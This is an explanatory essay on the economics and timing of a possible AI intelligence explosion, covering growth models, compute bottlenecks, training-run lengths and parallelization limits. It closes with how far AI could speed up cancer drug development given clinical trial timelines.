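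Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Capability then stays at T² until somebody builds more data centres. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit. Companies would also keep the gains they have already made, because a software-driven explosion would start from today's enormous training runs. But further improvements might help only in even larger training runs.

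Other flaws probably push the estimates down. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later steps, such as further training on particular tasks or giving the model tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model as much as five times more training compute would have, and occasionally as much as 100 times more. Measures of effort inside AI companies also miss ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would probably lower the measured growth in total effort and so raise the estimate of r.

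It is also unclear how to convert intelligence into research labour. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, more capable systems add more to E than the model assumes, which raises the effective r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring output by intelligence instead would lower r.

The equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It places no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress immediately. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time.

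### Whether compute would hold research back

AI researchers also need compute for experiments. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute to test ideas with. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra labour can make up for missing compute.

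At σ = 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. A second driver adds nothing if there is only one lorry. When σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments to an unlimited extent, perhaps by designing them better or by working out in advance which ones would fail. The usual formula is

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

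K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then can't rise above γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many researchers there are. With equal weights on labour and compute, and both set to 1 at the start, the ceiling is:

| σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research effort |
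|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a case close to the third row. With ρ at −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

Such a ceiling prevents endless acceleration, but progress could still speed up a lot before reaching it. Suppose that progress became 30 times faster overnight, that efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, and that β is 1. The first doubling would take four or five days, and each one after that would take twice as long as the last. Five doublings, nearly two years of progress at the old pace, would take less than five months, and the sixth would take about as long as a doubling does now. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling would be a factor of two, and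 hardly anyone would call the result an explosion. Knowing only that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether an explosion is possible.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which software progress would accelerate without limit on a fixed stock of chips. In the symbols of the growth equation, they are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
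|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

In the top row, labour can replace compute without limit, so the condition is the familiar r > 1. In the middle row, extra labour still helps, but less. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute's weight, γ, is about two thirds, so under this condition every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and none of their estimates stays above 1.

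The bottom row applies only if improvements get easier as researchers make more of them. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The parameter σ measures how easily compute and labour replace each other. One estimate of it uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company uses 2% more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1%, σ is 2. The estimate from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, was 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

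With one assumption changed, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The assumption concerns the size of experiments. The first calculation uses the total compute available for research, while the second uses the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Cheaper chips let companies use far more compute per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single experiment of that size became more expensive, even relative to wages.

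The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments by assumption, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

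Whether small experiments can predict what will work in large training runs is therefore crucial. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these methods. But a fixed advantage wouldn't change the long-run conditions. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are always sufficient, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the number of experiments it can run still stops growing when its stock of chips does. To keep escaping the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep learning more from ever smaller experiments.

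Eth and Davidson suggest another solution. Better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments each year. Chan and colleagues object that the same algorithms make full training runs more productive by the same proportion. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, a company can't run any more of them than before. This objection depends on the same unsettled assumption about how large experiments need to be.

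Tadepalli's simulations leave out compute for experiments altogether, so the 49% makes no allowance for this bottleneck.

### The objection that ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and that the usual arguments don't supply it. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He also expects progress to stall on whatever part of the process improves most slowly and to run into physical limits. And he observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess.

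Thorstad's evidence on ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort and results across many industries. Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising effort and falling productivity per researcher in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

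Eth and Davidson accept that AI researchers find the easiest improvements first, but they argue that the outcome depends on how quickly the work gets harder compared with how quickly the workforce grows. In most industries, an improvement doesn't create new researchers. A better wheat variety doesn't increase the number of plant breeders, for example, so steady progress requires somebody to keep hiring more. In automated AI research, each gain in efficiency adds researchers without any hiring. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress could accelerate in calendar time even while each further step took more effort, because writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on each other's work.

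Productivity per researcher can fall even when r is high, as it did for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. There was no explosion because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers, let alone more factories. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that fact is not enough to determine whether automated AI research would accelerate.

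To argue that AI software is on the favourable side of the line, Eth and Davidson compared how fast it has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They collected the time that efficiency took to double in several areas:

| Area | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 to 16 months |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go | 4 months |
| Training language models | About 8 months |
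| Running language models | About 4 months, partly because of cheaper hardware |

They conclude from such figures that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, with r somewhere between 1 and 4. They add that new abilities have contributed more to AI's usefulness than more efficient versions of old ones, and that measures of efficiency only partly capture this.

Thorstad's observation of linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them, so it is a weaker objection than it seems. Ord points out that a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and nobody knows which scale matters for research. Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Compute for experiments is a plausible bottleneck, and the only direct estimates of σ contradict each other.

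Judging AI software by the areas in which it has improved quickly could also mislead. Eth and Davidson report an analysis of how algorithms of all kinds improved over several decades when applied to very large problems. About a quarter of the algorithm families doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, another quarter took between one and three years, and close to half barely improved.

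## How short each round of improvement can be

A leading AI model takes about three months to train, and training runs have been getting longer. If every round of improvement has to include such a run, going from human level to far above it will take at least months, however much each round achieves. Doing so within days would require faster rounds that improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Developers already improve models this way, but nobody knows how far it can take them.

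### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described how ever shorter rounds could lead to unlimited progress by a fixed date. He started from the steady fall in the price of computing. If AI systems did the research behind it, faster computers would mean faster researchers. In Ord's simplified version of the model, every doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the total is

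2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so by then the computers would be infinitely fast. The premise has to fail before that. The twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, and in that time somebody would need to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

Solomonoff's own model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = k × c

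Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, and Solomonoff chose k so that the human community alone would double x every four years. As the community grows, the price of computing falls faster, so each dollar spent on AI computers adds more machine researchers.

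At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. This "infinity point" comes after about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and after about 21.5 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as at R = 1.

Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He instead estimated that the community would be at least 100 times larger after 11 years. He thought this would still be a shock, like receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

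### Improvement comes in steps

The growth equation for AI research can also reach infinity by a fixed date. In the example where r is 1.39, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time whenever the exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, is above 1, which is the same condition as r > 1.

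Ord objects that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. An AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can help, so improvement comes in steps. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound needs about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but it doesn't do the same for steps of several months.

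If the company in the example upgrades its automated researchers only once every three months and nothing else changes, the roughly 500-fold gain takes about 27 months instead of 17, because the researchers spend each round working at the level they had when it began. The vertical line also disappears, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

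Ord then lets the rounds get shorter and works out what a vertical line requires. Call the generation time of the nth round Tₙ and the improvement it brings ΔAₙ. The curve becomes vertical at some date if it meets both of these conditions, and otherwise it never does:

- The Zeno condition: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit into it.
- The boundlessness condition: ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … eventually exceeds any number.

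Rounds whose length shrinks towards zero can still fail the Zeno condition. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. The gain from each round can be tiny, as long as the sum of the gains has no upper limit.

| Length of the nth round, in years | Effect of the nth round on A | A after 25 months, starting from 1 | Vertical line |
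|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | Adds 1 | Already infinite | After 1 year |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | About 3 | After about 100 years |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | A number with 620 digits | Never |
| ¼ every time | Doubles A | 256 | Never |

The first three rows use Ord's examples. The second and third show how little we can learn from the theorem about the next few years. Growth in the second row is singular, Ord's word for growth towards a vertical line, but A has barely tripled after two years. Growth in the third row is extremely fast without being singular.

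For the same reason, today's measurements can't settle whether growth will approach a vertical line. Both conditions depend on all future rounds, and faster growth in one stretch can make up for slow growth in another. Ord counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

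Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. If the rate itself rises without limit, growth is faster than exponential, but it need not become infinite by a finite date. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow to about 310 times its starting value, compared with about three times at a steady 10%. It would still be finite on every future date. Treating the growth as continuous, Ord gives the formula e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

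A shrinking doubling time can mislead in the same way. Suppose three successive rounds take three months each and multiply A by 2, 4 and 16 respectively. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, although each round still takes three months.

In the usual continuous equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical line. With steps, such growth never does unless the generation time also shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects an explosion to go through several phases:

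- Before AI contributes much, human researchers drive exponential progress.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. Progress is now faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still improves AI by the same proportion, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
- AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

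The third phase could still be extremely fast. If every round doubles efficiency and the time per round falls from six months to one month, efficiency grows 4,096-fold a year instead of fourfold. Ord himself warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

A vertical line has an advantage over other shapes because it stays vertical when the scale changes. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, whereas exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. But some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but such a system might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

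### How long rounds take now

AI systems can improve themselves or their successors in several ways, and the time each round takes varies greatly between them. The estimates below come from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| What changes | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools and instructions | As little as seconds |
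| Further training of an existing model | Days to months |
| A new model trained from scratch | About three months for the training run |
| Better chips from existing factories | Many months |
| More chip factories | Years |
| A new way of printing circuits on chips | Decades |

The quickest rounds of improvement change the least about the system. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold repeatedly, but the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Further training changes more because it alters the model itself. Chan and colleagues say that repeatedly improving the same model might be a way to avoid long training runs, but that it is unclear how far this can go.

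The slower loops may be more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought puts the chance that a loop would accelerate by itself, once fully automated, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where each new factory takes years. These are rough judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

Hardware rounds may also lengthen as companies grow. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait between deciding to build and having the chips. By its estimate, this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

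### Why training runs last months

For a software-driven explosion, the most important delay is the initial training of a new model. In 2025 Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Companies trained for longer to put more compute into each model, and longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute.

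Very long runs eventually defeat their purpose. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts a month later it loses a month of computing, but the whole run benefits from a month's progress in algorithms and chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L yields effective compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold. Together that makes about fourfold a year, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected companies to reach this limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. An earlier version of the calculation, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

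The same formula implies that an intelligence explosion would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved ten times faster than now, the best length for a run would fall to about a month, and at a hundred times the pace it would be just over three days. A company that kept training for nine months would finish with a model that was far out of date. So the generation time could fall below three months as progress sped up, as it does in Solomonoff's model.

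But a shorter run on the same chips also does less computing. A company can use a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in less time or a better model in the same time, but the more of the gain it uses to shorten the run, the less is left to improve the model. The table shows ten successive training runs, the first lasting 100 days, if efficiency doubles from each run to the next.

| How the company uses each doubling | Tenth run lasts | All ten take | Effective compute in the tenth run, compared with the first |
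|---|---|---|---|
| All on better models | 100 days | 1,000 days | 512 times |
| Half on better models, half on shorter runs | 4.4 days | 331 days | 23 times |
| All on shorter runs | 4.7 hours | 200 days | The same |

Only the middle row meets both of Ord's conditions, and it has a vertical line after 341 days. In the top row the runs never get shorter, and in the bottom row the models never get more training. The middle row relies on the generous assumption that researchers still find a full doubling when they have only a few days to look for it.

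In a rough research note, *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch block a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) simulated how training time affects the length of the explosion. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than seven months.

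These delays are larger than Davidson's theoretical analysis predicts. The theory assumes that training runs shorten gradually as the explosion approaches, so they are already short when it begins, whereas the simulation starts with long runs. Which starting point is more realistic depends on what companies do in the years before full automation. Epoch AI's data show that until 2025 they were using both their efficiency gains and longer training runs to build better models.

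Better models also need better training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI systems surpass human level, they will have to generate this data themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, since training by trial and reward already produces superhuman-quality data in some fields.

Because so much depends on these delays, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for initial training and for later training on verifiable rewards.

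### What extra researchers can't do at the same time

A company with millions of automated researchers could try to shorten each round by dividing up the work. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual growth models overestimate how well this works. Unlike a second factory, which doubles output, a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. The models account for some duplication through the parameter λ, but they set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

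Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, with each attempt depending on the results of the one before. Better tools could remove some of the waiting. For instance, with an accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at once.

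He calls such tools parallelization technology and gives it a place in the growth model. Effective research effort equals the number of researchers or the number that current tools can usefully employ at once, whichever is smaller. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast that second number grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models are right.
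- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This makes the historical estimates of r less conclusive, because in Trammell's model an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

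One limit on the speed of AI research is that experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. During training, each adjustment of a network's numbers starts from the result of the previous one. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes at least half a second, the run lasts nearly six days or more, no matter how many chips the company owns. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or a method with fewer steps can shorten each run. The company can't avoid these steps by testing every possible network at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion versions to test.

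The other limit is coordination. A million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. New copies of an AI system start with everything the original knows, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off gain when AI systems replace human researchers. But copies of the same model share blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

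His argument applies to adding researchers, not to improving them. A system with better judgement about which experiments to run needs fewer rounds to reach the same result, even if there is a limit on how much work can be done in parallel. How much that limit matters is still unknown, and hardly anyone has studied it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

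### Years of progress in a year, a fortnight and ninety minutes

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much AI progress could fit into one year once AI systems do all AI research. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought reports their central estimate of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

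By Forethought's figures, effective training compute, which combines better software with more hardware, has recently doubled about every three months. Three years of progress are therefore 12 doublings. Fitting them into one year with three-month rounds would require an eightfold gain per round, which is demanding but conceivable. Ten years of progress are 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold gain. Fitting those into one year would require a thousandfold gain per three-month round, or a tenfold gain per monthly round. It would also use up nearly all the improvement that Forethought thinks software has left before it reaches physical limits.

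Forethought puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling every day or so. Two weeks at that speed would bring about 14 doublings, or three and a half years of progress at the recent pace. That is a somewhat larger increase in effective compute than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. No one knows whether it would turn a system as good as human researchers into a superintelligence.

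The two weeks would have to begin at top speed, however, which takes time to reach. Training a model as good as today's in one day instead of 100 requires software 100 times as efficient. That would take more than four years of algorithmic progress at the current rate, or about five months at ten times that rate, and all of the gains would go into shorter training runs rather than better models. A takeoff lasting days is therefore most plausible at the end of an acceleration that has already lasted many months. The main alternative is that an existing model could make most of the improvement through further training and better scaffolds, without a successor.

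In either case, almost all the work would have to be done on computers. No new chips would arrive in time, and experiments would have to be small enough to finish within hours and still predict what works at full size.

In Urban's story, the machine takes much less time than that, going from a new theory of physics to superintelligence in ninety minutes. Even at Forethought's top speed, ninety minutes would produce only as much progress as about six days at today's pace.

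## Curing cancer: what intelligence can and cannot hurry

New drugs typically take ten years to go from first human trial to approval. AI can now do much of the work that comes before those trials, and an AI-designed drug with an AI-chosen target entered its final phase of trials in September 2026. More intelligence could produce more and better drugs, and very effective drugs need smaller trials. But it still takes at least five years to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years.

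### What a cure would mean

Cancer is more than 200 different diseases, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, and progress against them has been very uneven. Doctors can treat some leukaemias by removing a patient's immune cells, reprogramming them to attack the cancer and putting them back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts these leukaemias as largely cured in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But five-year survival for oesophageal cancer rose only from about 20% in 2011 to 21.9% in 2025, according to *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) by Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute.

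Cancers also evolve under treatment. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and a drug kills all except the one in ten million that happen to carry a protective mutation. The scan looks clear, but 100 resistant cells remain. If they double every two months, the tumour is back to its old size in just under four years. A second drug could kill the last 100 cells, unless the same mutation protects against both drugs or the patient can't tolerate the combination. Because cancers can return like this, trials often have to follow patients for years.

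People who predict a cure for cancer mean different things by it. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said new AI supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years (Fortune, *The U.S. just bet $1 billion*, 2025). Amodei thinks deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, with a few rare and difficult cancers remaining. Either result would require many treatments, each with its own trials.

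### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps drive the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right part of the body and isn't obviously poisonous. They test it on cells and animals, but the results are unreliable. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer*, a review article, cites a finding that only 11% of landmark studies of cancer treatments held up when other scientists repeated them.

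Trials in people have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, usually healthy volunteers, although cancer trials often use patients. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug.

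Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that this clinical stage took a total of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Treating and observing patients takes up only part of that time. Enrolling patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, an increase that IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) attributes largely to a higher proportion of cancer trials. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies spend those gaps analysing results, deciding whether to continue and preparing the next trial, work that AI could plausibly speed up.

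Most drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which analysed more than 400,000 records of trials from 2000 to 2015, puts the chance at 3.4% for cancer drugs, a figure the stem-cell review repeats, and 33.4% for vaccines. At those rates, about 15 drugs enter trials for each one that wins approval, and about 29 in cancer.

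### How far AI has got

AI made its first big contribution to this process with AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Hassabis and Manyika describe how AlphaFold 3 extended these to pairs of molecules, including a protein and a possible drug. Such predictions help chemists design a molecule for a chosen target more than they help them choose the target. Transformer explains that before any breast cancer cells spread, the tumour is already releasing proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for their arrival. Someone could know the exact shape of all those proteins without knowing how to stop the cancer from spreading.

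Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. One AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as the target from data on gene activity, and another generated molecules to block it, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. The original paper on the drug, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

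The next trial, in China, divided 71 patients into four roughly equal groups. Three took different doses and one took a placebo, for up to 12 weeks and alongside their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients tolerated the drug, with rare side effects that included liver problems and diarrhoea. Researchers measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a deep breath. This volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

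An improvement is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether people live longer. Settling that requires a Phase III trial, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the world's first such trial of a drug created with generative AI.

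The developers of a Moderna cancer vaccine that made headlines in August 2026 used machine learning, but they had begun trials before ChatGPT launched and laboratory work years before that. Some people in the technology industry presented the vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines, which Transformer considers a huge stretch. As of August, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market for any disease.

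Comparing many drugs gives a better idea of AI's effect than looking at any single drug. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small drug companies' projects with and without verified use of AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI projects succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare.

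The equal rates in Phase II are partly good news, because if AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them would have failed in Phase II. But Phase II is where researchers first learn whether a drug works against the disease, and AI has not yet shown an advantage there. Roland also cautions that the sample is fairly small and that success rates across the whole industry did not change.

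### If discovery took no time

Suppose an AI system could find a target and design a molecule instantly. Rentosertib's developers needed about a year and a half for this, and the clinical stage takes a median of ten years. Leaving aside the safety tests between the two, the total would fall from 11.5 years to 10, or by 13%. If discovery without AI took five years, the total would fall from 15 years to 10, and drugs would arrive only 1.5 times as fast because the trials would take as long as before.

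An intelligence explosion could be over long before that. In the earlier example with r at 1.39, AI progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, while a typical trial now takes 16.3 months just to enrol its patients.

Now suppose that AI also doubles the success rate. Companies would need to start trials of seven or eight drugs for each approval instead of 15. For cancer drugs, they would need about 15 instead of 29. The same number of trials would eventually produce twice as many new drugs, or 158 a year worldwide compared with 79 in 2025. Each drug would still spend ten years in trials, so most of the extra drugs would appear only after a decade.

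A higher success rate brings forward the first effective drug for a particular disease, because researchers waste less time on failures. The table shows the average wait for such a drug for one type of cancer, assuming that each new drug has the same independent chance of success and that a successful one takes ten years to win approval.

| New drugs entering trials each year | 3.4% succeed | 6.8% succeed |
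|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 years | 24 years |
| 5 | 15.3 years | 12.4 years |
| 30 | 10.5 years | 10.1 years |

Doubling the success rate shortens the wait by 14 years if researchers try one drug a year, but by only about five months if they try 30. More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but neither more attempts nor a higher success rate can bring the wait below the ten years that trials take. If trials took two years, every figure in the table would fall by eight years.

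Assuming that each drug's chance of success is independent makes the bottom row look too good. Drugs for the same disease often rest on the same theory of what causes it, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail. Thirty attempts then achieve little more than one. Greater intelligence has the most to offer in improving our understanding of the disease, which could help all thirty.

### Amodei's compressed century

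Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period begins when somebody builds what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, he writes, and many experiments have to happen one after another, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. He therefore rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days.

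His argument for a tenfold speed-up starts from his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once.

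The CRISPR story is good evidence that biology sometimes lacks insight rather than data. It is weaker evidence for a general tenfold speed-up, because Amodei chose his examples already knowing which old clues had mattered. In 1990, a very intelligent system would have had to pick CRISPR out of thousands of other puzzling observations and test many of them in a laboratory to find out which were useful.

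Amodei also expects human scientists to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, because death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, death rates would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. His tenfold speed-up would therefore produce an 87% fall in a decade. Reaching his own figure of 95% in that time would require AI to speed up cancer research more than he assumes for biology as a whole.

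The prediction also depends on much faster trials. If AI discovers a drug three years into Amodei's forecast period and the clinical stage takes another ten, the drug arrives in year 13, too late for his forecast. There would also be no time to learn from a failure and try again. Amodei assumes each drug takes about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts where necessary. His precedent is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

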